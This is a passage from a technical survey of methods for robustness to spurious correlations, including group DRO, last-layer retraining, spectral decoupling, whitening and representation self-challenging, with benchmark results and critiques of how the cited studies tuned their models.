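A fair comparison between group DRO and upweighting has to regularise both. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM, upweighting and group DRO over the same penalty strengths and stopped each at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO beat upweighting, which sampled equally from every group, by 3.4 points of worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI. If we treat the test errors as independent, these leads are about 2.0, 1.5 and 6 times their standard errors, so only the MultiNLI result is decisive.

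Group DRO also had the adjustment $C$ to tune, which upweighting did not. Without the adjustment, penalised group DRO had reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, below upweighting's 88.0%, though Sagawa and colleagues had tuned that earlier model less extensively. The adjustment may account for much of group DRO's lead on Waterbirds, but it can't explain the lead on MultiNLI, where they think upweighting put too much emphasis on the rarest group. Upweighting also had lower average accuracy than ERM on MultiNLI, 81.2% compared with 82.8%.

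### Noisy gradients

Anything that keeps training and test behaviour close could in principle replace the penalty. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, use differential privacy to do this. A training algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if swapping one training example multiplies the probability of any set of trained models by at most $e^\epsilon$, plus a small $\delta$. Such an algorithm can't memorise a single photograph of a blond man, because the trained network hardly depends on whether that photograph was in the data.

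The usual private algorithm changes gradient descent in two ways. It shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the average gradient of the batch. Kulynych and colleagues prove that for any quantity between 0 and 1 computed from an example and the trained model, such as whether the prediction is correct, the expected values on training and fresh data differ by at most

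$$\frac{e^\epsilon-1+2\delta}{e^\epsilon+1}$$

With $\delta=0$, the bound is 5 percentage points at $\epsilon=0.1$ but 46 points at $\epsilon=1$, so it is useful only with very strong privacy. A related theorem covers accuracy on small subgroups, again as an average over possible training sets.

A small generalisation gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy on a subgroup. Private training on its own can lower accuracy more for some groups than for others, just as the $\ell_2$ penalty did when combined with ERM. But it helps the effects of interventions on the training data carry over to new data. Kulynych and colleagues found that sampling small groups in CelebA more often had little effect on test accuracy for blond men under ordinary gradient descent, but raised it as intended under private training.

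They also tried a version that takes less compute, which adds noise to the gradients without meeting the definition of privacy. They report that it competes with leading methods on five datasets, but their theorem doesn't cover this version. Penalising large logits also stops the training loss from vanishing, without adding noise.

### Throwing data away

Weighting examples can lose its effect when a network fits every training example. An alternative is subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, and then trains with ERM. In the linear example, this can change the final model because $w$ becomes a sum over only the remaining inputs.

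Balancing the groups in this way discards at least 95% of each training set, leaving 224 of 4,795 examples in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 in MultiNLI. Upweighting keeps all the data but shows the network each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, which gives it more chances to memorise them.

A milder version balances only the classes, so it needs no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites an earlier study in which subsampling the large classes, or sampling the classes equally often, improved group robustness. This should help when a group does badly because its class is rare. It can't remove a link between background and label, because the mix of backgrounds within each class stays the same. Balancing waterbirds and landbirds, for example, would still leave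 about 95% of the waterbirds on water.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learnt to recognise the bird. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) builds a method on this observation, called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network with ERM on all the data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into logits, and keep everything before it fixed.
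3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group has the same number of examples.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the third step as a logistic regression on the features. In the small dataset the background no longer predicts the label, so the new layer is more likely to rely on the features of the bird. The method needs group labels only for this dataset and does not retrain the whole network.

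The small dataset should contain only examples that the network has not trained on. A network that has fitted the 56 waterbirds on land gives them nearly zero loss, so retraining on them would barely change the last layer. The network still makes mistakes on new examples, which retraining can correct. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies the same principle to a single training set. The method learns the features on one part, retrains the classifier on the other, and tunes only the size of the split. It consistently compared well with group DRO in the paper's image and text experiments.

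DFR also assumes that the useful features survive to the last layer, but networks sometimes discard important attributes earlier, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They selected features from all the layers and retrained a classifier on them, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. ERM may therefore learn more than its predictions suggest, though some of it may be lost before the last layer.

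### Training without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced the two-stage method already compared with Just Mix Once, which replaces the missing labels with a network's own mistakes. If $E$ is the set of training examples that the first network gets wrong, the second network minimises a loss with a higher weight $\kappa>1$ on that set:

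$$\min_\theta\ \ \kappa\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

If the first network fit all the data, $E$ would be empty and the second stage would be plain ERM. The first stage therefore uses regularisation. Regularised ERM did poorly on Waterbirds because it misclassified many examples from the rare groups, but here those errors are useful because they place the examples in $E$.

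In the comparison by Giannone and colleagues, Just Train Twice closed most of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only about half of it on MultiNLI. This may be because many mistakes on MultiNLI have nothing to do with negation, which would make the error set a poorer substitute for the rare groups.

Another option is to use group DRO with approximate group labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Combining these five attributes with hair colour gives 64 groups. Group DRO with a strong penalty still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

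Choosing the final model still requires group labels. If we chose from the table of Sagawa and colleagues' results by average test accuracy alone, we would pick group DRO under standard settings on Waterbirds (76.9% worst-group accuracy, when the best available is 86.0%), ERM with a strong penalty on CelebA (37.8%, when the best is 88.3%), and ERM with early stopping on MultiNLI (66.0%, when the best is 77.7%). Group DRO depends on good regularisation settings, and finding them requires a validation set on which we can measure each group's accuracy.

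Standard benchmarks make this search easier than it would usually be. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation set equally between land and water backgrounds, although the training set is heavily skewed. They did this to compare methods on stable hyperparameters, and they warn that a skewed validation set would make tuning harder and noisier.

### Eight examples in the rare group

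Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and DFR under much harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group made up 1% of the data, so it had eight training and two validation images. The "balanced" versions had two rare groups and the "unbalanced" versions had one.

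The tasks varied in difficulty. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the network has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the spurious attribute. Two tasks use CelebA. One is the usual task of detecting blond hair, and the other is detecting smiles, where the spurious attribute is the opacity of an added watermark. The Camelyon17 tumour task uses only two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading clue to their stage of growth. Delzer and Bender used Follicles in its original proportions, so its smallest group had 93 training images.

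They first trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters with ERM, then applied each method to that finished network. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, using the true group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, unbalanced | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| CelebA smiling, balanced | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| CelebA smiling, unbalanced | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
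| CelebA blond, balanced | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| CelebA blond, unbalanced | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, balanced | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, unbalanced | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO beat ERM in eight of the nine cases and DFR in seven. Averaged over the rows, accuracy was 22% for ERM, 36% for DFR and 48% for group DRO. These gains still leave both methods far less accurate than they are on the standard benchmarks, and neither helped much on blond hair.

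Delzer and Bender's setup put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, they retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, usually 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero from the start and the layer hardly changed. DFR beat group DRO on Follicles, where the network initially classified only 82% of the 372 retraining images correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about retraining on memorised examples than about DFR with fresh data.

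Group DRO also started from a biased network instead of a pretrained one, with a weight decay of 0.1 in most cases. It often needed several hundred passes to reach its best validation result. Starting from a network that already fits the data probably slows training, because the group losses provide little signal until regularisation raises them again.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did better, averaging 63% over the same nine cases. It edits images until the network's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the true class has changed too. If the true class is the same, it adds the edited image to the training data. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so this method had information that the others lacked. It also needs a generative model to make the edits.

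With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of scoring 100%, so choosing the best checkpoint depends partly on chance. This shows in a second set of runs, where Delzer and Bender inferred the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that the network relied on. On the balanced smiling task, only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% with the true labels to 40.8% with the inferred ones. On unbalanced Camelyon17, it fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy. On four of the nine datasets, the clustering gave no usable labels.

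### Language models

In the most recent test on language models, *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained models to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, the model outputs one or more of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, along with one of 38 sub-codes and the phrase that supports it. The nine codes serve as the groups, so nobody has to annotate the groups separately.

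They fine-tuned Llama models of four sizes. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100. STaR-DRO is their own modification of group DRO.

| Parameters | Code: ordinary | Code: group DRO | Code: STaR-DRO | Sub-code: ordinary | Sub-code: group DRO | Sub-code: STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 | 63.21 | 61.86 | 64.45 |
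| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 | 64.90 | 63.55 | 66.03 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 | 66.52 | 64.31 | 66.80 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 | 67.78 | 68.68 | 69.30 |

Group DRO lowered both scores in the three smaller models and raised both in the largest. STaR-DRO did better than group DRO throughout. Fodeh and colleagues claim that it also improved on ordinary fine-tuning at every size, but the smallest model's code score fell from 77.86 to 77.78. Several of the gains are about one point, and the comparison has no error bars.

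With Group DRO, the 3-billion-parameter model's mean validation loss over the nine groups fell from 0.328 to 0.301, but code F1 fell by 2.1 points and sub-code F1 by 1.4. This can happen because the loss covers every token of the output, including copied phrases and punctuation, whereas F1 counts only the final labels. A model can become more confident about the easy tokens and still choose more wrong codes. The reported loss is an average over groups, so the worst group's loss may not have fallen.

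Rarer codes were not harder in this task. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the same model had a mean loss of 0.313 on codes with fewer than 50 annotations and 0.358 on codes with at least 100. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ would have shifted training towards groups that already had lower loss.

STaR-DRO differs from group DRO in how it sets the weights. It tracks a moving average of each group's loss, because a small batch may contain few or no examples of a given code. It compares these averages with the mean for the current batch, and its update can set the weight of an easy group to exactly zero. Finally, it converts each weight $q_g$ into a multiplier for the loss. With $G$ groups and an upper limit $U$,

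$$m_g=1+(U-1)\left(\frac{\max(0,\,Gq_g-1)}{G-1}\right)^{0.75}$$

A group at or below the uniform weight of $1/G$ keeps a multiplier of 1. With nine groups and $U=10$, a group holding half the total weight gets a multiplier of 5.8.

Fodeh and colleagues argue that this avoids downweighting the easier groups. That is only partly true, because they divide the weighted loss by the sum of the multipliers. If half of a batch has a multiplier of 5.8 and the other half has 1, the second half's share of the loss weight drops from 50% to 15%. Limiting the multipliers still seems to help. Without the limit, the 3-billion-parameter model's code F1 fell from 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning to 0.6 below it, and the loss on frequent codes rose from 0.309 to 0.346.

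Regularisation also helped Fodeh and colleagues, who trained for only three passes and began reweighting in the second. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's validation loss on all nine codes and narrowed its range across codes from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. They describe this as roughly halving the spread, but by these figures it fell by about a third. Both runs used STaR-DRO, so the comparison can't show whether weight decay helps group-robust training more than it would help ordinary fine-tuning.

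## Penalising large logits

Spectral decoupling (SD) adds a penalty on the squared logits to the loss, so it limits a network's outputs, whereas weight decay limits its parameters. It needs no group or domain labels in training and adds almost no computation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* to remedy the problem named in the title, where learning stalls on useful features once a stronger feature has made the training loss small.

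### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Pezeshki and colleagues first show the problem on a toy dataset with two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small ReLU network learnt a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but SD did.

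The cause is the gradient of cross-entropy, which a model with two inputs can illustrate. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let every example have an easy input $x_1=3y$ and a harder one $x_2=y$. Both identify the class perfectly, but the first has a larger scale. A linear model has the logit $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its margin $m=y\hat y$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient for the harder input is

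$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 when the margin reaches 5, whichever input produced that margin. An example that the model already classifies confidently from $x_1$ therefore contributes almost nothing to learning about $x_2$.

After 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, $w_2$ is 0.69. Without the easy input, it would be 4.57. If the easy input then reverses at test time, the margin is −5.5 and the model is confidently wrong, although the harder input is still enough to classify every example correctly.

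Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can help if the dominant feature also works on the test data, because ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting. Using SD therefore means assuming that the weaker features are worth learning.

### The formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues analyse a linearised network. When a network is extremely wide, its parameters barely move during training, so its logits are approximately a linear function of them, $\hat{\mathbf y}=\Phi\theta$. Here $\hat{\mathbf y}$ lists the logits of all $n$ training examples, and $\Phi$ records how much each parameter changes each logit. With the labels on the diagonal of a matrix $Y$, a singular value decomposition gives

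$$Y\Phi=USV^\top$$

Each row of $V^\top$ is a feature. The diagonal entry $s_j$ of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is $\mathbf z=U^\top Y\hat{\mathbf y}$, so $z_j$ is large when the network uses feature $j$ heavily.

Let $z_j^*$ be the response at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

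$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

In words, making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$.

Their Theorem 2 proves that this happens in a small case. It assumes a linearised network, two classes, and cross-entropy with weight decay. There are two features, with $s_1^2>s_2^2$, and a small amount $\delta$ of coupling between them:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2}&-\delta\\ \delta&\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

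If $\delta$ were zero, each feature would belong to its own example or block of examples, and neither would affect the other. With coupling, $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)$ is negative, so increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the learned response to the weaker one. The proof approximates the training equations and keeps only first-order terms in $\delta$, so it covers only weak coupling.

These features are directions derived from the training data and need not match human concepts such as colour or shape. In the two-input example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always occur in the same ratio, so the decomposition gives only one feature, and there is no second feature to starve under the formal definition. The theorem supports the informal account of starvation but does not fully capture it.

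### Why the coupling disappears

SD replaces the weight-decay term with a penalty on the logits:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\hat y_i^2$$

To compare the two penalties, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the training problem using one number $\alpha_i$ per example. The loss on an example with margin $m_i$ equals the maximum of $H(\alpha_i)-\alpha_im_i$ over $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, where $H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$. The maximum is at $\alpha_i=1/(1+e^{m_i})$, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. So $\alpha_i$ measures how much example $i$ still contributes to the gradient.

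For given values of $\alpha$, the best parameters have an explicit formula. Substituting it leaves a problem in $\alpha$ alone, which gradient ascent can solve. With weight decay, the equation is

$$\dot\alpha_i=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac1\lambda\sum_k\big(US^2U^\top\big)_{ik}\,\alpha_k\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sum is the coupling term. It makes each example's $\alpha_i$ depend on the others, and strong features have the most influence because of the factor $S^2$.

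The logit penalty equals $\frac\lambda2\lVert SV^\top\theta\rVert^2$, so it penalises each direction in proportion to its squared strength. The formula for the best parameters then contains an extra factor $S^{-2}$, and the matrix in the coupling term becomes

$$US^2S^{-2}U^\top=UU^\top=I$$

What remains is a separate equation for each example:

$$\dot\alpha_i=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

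The cancellation works for any amount of coupling, but $UU^\top$ is the identity only if the linearised network can set every training logit independently. In a less flexible model, some coupling remains. The equations also describe only the end point of training. Pezeshki and colleagues note that training on $\alpha$ and training on the parameters reach the same end point but can take different paths. Ordinary gradient descent with SD can still learn the strong features first, so stopping early may lose part of the benefit.

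### The same margin on every example

Training stops when $\dot\alpha_i=0$. Because $\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}$ is just the margin, this condition becomes

$$\lambda m=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

For a positive example with $\lambda=0.1$, the solution is a logit of about 1.63. Both sides of the equation are then about 0.163, and the probability of the correct class is about 0.84. Below this value, cross-entropy pushes the logit up more strongly than the penalty pulls it down, and above it the penalty is stronger.

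| $\lambda$ | Final margin | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The condition is the same for every training example, so SD pushes a flexible network towards the same margin on all of them, however rare their groups are. All groups then have the same training loss, which is roughly the goal of group DRO, though group DRO needs group labels.

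In the two-input model, SD changes which input the model relies on only if the inputs sometimes disagree. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, SD caps the margin but leaves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so the model still misclassifies examples whose easy input is reversed. Suppose instead that 5% of the examples are exceptions with $x_1=-3y$. The margin is $3w_1+w_2$ on the common examples and $-3w_1+w_2$ on the exceptions, and the two are equal only if $w_1=0$. With $\lambda=0.1$, SD ends at $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1.63$ for any nonzero share of exceptions. ERM keeps a weight of about 0.49 on the easy input, so its margin is about 2.9 lower on the exceptions than on the common examples.

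SD therefore needs exceptions in the training data, as LISA and Just Mix Once do. It also cannot control how a network reaches the common margin. On Waterbirds, a large network could reach it for the 56 training images of waterbirds on land by memorising them, which would not help it classify new ones.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli et al., 2023) also supports the equal-margin account, at least for linear models. It treats SD as one of several losses that discourage overly large margins. On a linear model, these losses gave better test accuracy than ERM and a lower test loss on the group that the shortcut misclassifies.

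In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study linear classifiers with any convex logit penalty, and penalise squared logits in their experiments. They find that the penalty makes the training logits cluster around a finite target, whereas unpenalised training keeps enlarging the margins. If the inputs are Gaussian, the classifier converges to Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the class means relative to the spread within each class. In that case, the strength of the penalty changes the size of the logits but not the direction, so it shouldn't affect accuracy.

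They tested this with a linear classifier on fixed ResNet-18 features. Accuracy jumped when they added the penalty, then levelled off as they strengthened it. When they increased the variation unrelated to the class, accuracy fell sharply without the penalty and less with it. They leave open what happens when the network learns its features along with the classifier, which is the case that matters most for SD.

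### Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues ran their main experiments on ordinary networks that learn their features. On Colored MNIST they merged the two training domains for SD, so it did not use domain labels, whereas IRM and risk extrapolation (another explicit-invariance method) did. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over ten runs.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
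| ERM | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| IRM | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| SD | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

SD beat ERM by almost 45 points and matched the two methods that use domain labels to within about one standard deviation. But Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed. They present the result only as a sign that SD can give some control over which features a network learns. The best setting in their search switched the penalty on at step 450, when they saw ordinary overfitting begin. They suggest that SD might therefore be tunable without the test domain, but they do not test the idea.

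A second experiment shows how SD gets its accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits from the test images, leaving only the colours. ERM and SD both scored 9.4%, so both had learnt to follow colour, while IRM scored 49.6%, about chance. But SD was less confident than ERM. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero when a network is certain, was 0.41 for SD and 0.00 for ERM. With the digits restored, the SD network's evidence from shape usually outweighed its weaker evidence from colour, and it scored 67.2%, while ERM scored 23.9%.

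With SD, unlike with explicit invariance, the network still uses the spurious feature, so it could fail on a test image with a vivid colour and a badly drawn digit.

The equal-margin theory does not describe this experiment well. If every training example had the same positive margin, training accuracy would be 100%, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. The SD network's training accuracy was 70%, so about three in ten training examples had a negative margin. The reported penalty coefficient of 0.00002 also seems too small to reduce training accuracy by 21 points, because the formula allows margins of almost 9 at that value. The code may scale the penalty differently from the formula, which is worth checking before reusing the coefficient.

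Pezeshki and colleagues also tested networks against adversarial attacks. SD raised accuracy under attack from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed at about 93%, and from 14.3% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100. They chose the penalty by the average of clean and attacked accuracy, so these results too come from tuning on the shift being tested. The attack follows the gradient of the network's loss, and large logit penalties can change that gradient, so part of the gain might come from a less effective attack.

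### CelebA and the four-parameter version

On CelebA, the plain penalty did less well than a variant with a target $\gamma$ for the logits:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{\mathbf y}-\gamma\rVert^2$$

Pezeshki and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ separately for each class, which makes four hyperparameters, and chose the values with the best worst-group performance. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time and needs no group labels in training.

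| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61 | 40.35 |
| Learning from Failure | not reported | 81.24 |
| SD, four parameters | 91.64 | 83.24 |
| Group DRO | 91.76 | 87.78 |

SD more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy and came within five points of group DRO, although it used group labels only for tuning.

Part of the gain may instead come from a general push towards predicting "blond". The tuned values are $\lambda=0.088$ and $\gamma=0.44$ for dark hair, and $\lambda=0.012$ and $\gamma=2.5$ for blond hair, which is much rarer. With these values, the loss in the published formula is lowest at a logit of −1.55 for dark hair and 4.0 for blond hair, so the target margin is larger for blond hair. This should help the worst group, blond men, even if the network learns no new features. Balancing the classes has a similar effect, but the experiment did not include a class-balanced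 baseline.

### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

The most useful outside test of SD comes from medical imaging. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect prostate cancer on stained tissue slides from 30 patients at Helsinki University Hospital. They trained five networks with SD and five with weight decay, using the same random image transformations for both.

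Pohjonen and colleagues used the plain penalty here and chose $\lambda=0.01$ on validation patients, without looking at the test data. SD was more accurate on all four test sets, by 0.35 points on the one closest to the training data and by 9.5 points on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. This is the best evidence that SD can help on a new domain under fair model selection. Its one weakness is that they searched over six penalty strengths for SD but report a single fixed strength for weight decay.

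Part of the advantage seems to come from staining, which differs between hospitals. Adjusting the colours of the Radboud slides to match the training slides improved the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points, but they remained about 2 points behind the SD networks tested on unadjusted slides. In simulations, the SD networks also lost less accuracy than the weight-decay networks when the images were blurred (up to 12.4 points less) or when the pink stain, eosin, was weakened. SD made no difference when the other stain, haematoxylin, was weakened. So SD protected the networks against several changes that the training transformations did not include, but not against all of them.

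The results are much weaker when the training data contain a deliberate shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that the squares became a sign of benign tissue. At test time, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did. The control networks trained on data in which every image had the squares. "Recall" in the table is the share of cancerous images that the networks detected.

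| Training | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| SD, four parameters | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, no shortcut in the data | 87.5% | 83.2% |

The plain penalty did not help. The gain appeared only with the four-parameter version, after extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the tuned values reduced accuracy considerably. This sensitivity contrasts with the flat accuracy curve that Beck and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

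The tuned values in the preprint by Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) are lopsided in the same way as those for CelebA. By the formula, the best logit is about 6 for cancerous images and −1 for benign ones. The shortcut makes networks miss cancers, so a general push towards "cancer" would offset it. Maps of the image regions behind the predictions did not differ significantly between SD and weight decay, which also suggests that the networks may not have learnt very different features. Lowering the threshold for predicting cancer in the weight-decay networks would have been a simple check.

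Pohjonen and colleagues found a similar result with a real shortcut. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, first using positive and negative cases from similar sources, then adding over 100,000 negative X-rays from a single hospital, so that a network could do well just by recognising the hospital. Adding these X-rays lowered AUROC on outside data by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other, so SD did not prevent the networks from learning the shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues claim that SD had the higher AUROC with both training sets (0.812 and 0.747, against 0.778 and 0.711), but in the two sentences where they report these numbers, they give the higher ones to the other method. They attribute SD's advantage to general robustness and recommend removing obvious shortcuts from the training data.

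### When equal margins still use the shortcut

SD can keep a spurious feature even when it works as intended. For a linear classifier on centred data, the sum of squared logits is

$$\sum_i(w\cdot x_i)^2=(n-1)\,w^\top\hat\Sigma\,w$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they all have variance 1 and no correlation with each other. After whitening, the right-hand side is an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty, so SD on the original inputs amounts to weight decay on whitened ones. The large scale of an easy feature then no longer gives it an advantage.

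Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, calculate what this achieves in a simple model. One input equals the label plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A second equals a spurious attribute plus noise of the same variance, multiplied by a scale factor. The remaining inputs are pure noise, and there are more of them than training examples. The whitened classifier gives every training example the same margin, which is also where SD ends if gradient descent starts from zero. With many examples, and after correcting for scale, the ratio of the weight on the spurious input to the weight on the useful one approaches

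$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between attribute and label in training. If they agree 90% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.8. With $\sigma=0.1$ the ratio is about 2%, so the classifier almost ignores the shortcut. With $\sigma=1$ it is 59%. When the useful feature is noisy, the shortcut carries extra information about the training labels, and equalising the margins does not remove it.

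Holstege and colleagues then tested whitening on features from fine-tuned networks, with a logistic regression as the last layer. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. They used a smoothed estimate of the covariance matrix, balanced the classes and did not test SD itself, so their results are only indirect evidence for SD on these datasets. They suggest that whitening failed on MultiNLI because negation words may not be a "simple" feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variance. In that case, a penalty aimed at dominant features would also help little.

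## Regularisers that use gradients

Every method so far uses gradients to update the network, but some regularisers also use them to decide what to train on or where to measure the loss. Representation self-challenging uses the gradient with respect to the network's internal features, while sharpness-aware minimisation uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Neither method needs domain or group labels.

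### Muting the strongest features

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, introduced representation self-challenging (RSC). Spectral decoupling counters gradient starvation by limiting the logits, whereas RSC temporarily removes the features that dominate. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Run the network up to its last convolutional layer to get the features $z$.
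2. Compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the features, $g=\partial s_y/\partial z$. A large entry means that a small increase in that feature would raise the logit a lot.
3. Set the features with the largest gradients to zero.
4. Compute the loss from the remaining features and update the whole network.

At test time the network keeps all its features. In a ResNet-18, the features form a 7×7 grid of cells with 512 channels each. RSC can mute whole cells, which correspond to regions of the image, or whole channels, which correspond to one kind of feature wherever it appears. Huang and colleagues used both, each with a probability of one half. They muted a third of the cells or channels in only a third of the images in each batch.

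The published rule for choosing cells, which averages each cell's gradient over channels, seems incomplete because it gives every cell the same score in a standard ResNet. The network averages the 49 cells and then applies one linear layer, so the derivative of a logit with respect to channel $c$ is $w_c/49$ in every cell. A reimplementation needs another way to rank the cells, such as the product of gradient and activation.

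The original experiments on PACS gave large gains. The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out domains.

| Network | Training | Sketches | Photographs | Average of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| ResNet-18 | RSC | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 70.63 | 97.66 | 83.29 |
| ResNet-50 | RSC | 83.35 | 97.92 | 87.83 |

Sketches gained most, perhaps because they have no colour for a network trained on the other domains to rely on. With a ResNet-18, muting the features with the largest gradients gave 85.15%, compared with 82.91% for those with the largest activations and 81.22% for features chosen at random.

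However, Huang and colleagues chose the share of features to mute, and several other settings, by accuracy on the held-out domains of PACS. They also copied the baseline figures from earlier papers. Their reported gains are therefore probably too high, and DomainBed later reran the method and found no improvement over ERM. Their results on other datasets are less affected by this problem because they reused the PACS settings. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, accuracy with the older AlexNet rose from 72.76% to 75.43%.

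### When the muted features are the right ones

RSC is based on the premise that the features a network relies on most are the ones likely to fail in a new domain. Huang and colleagues give the example of a child who learns from a picture book that cats have chubby faces. That feature is enough to classify every animal in the book, so she has no reason to notice ears or paws until someone asks for another difference.

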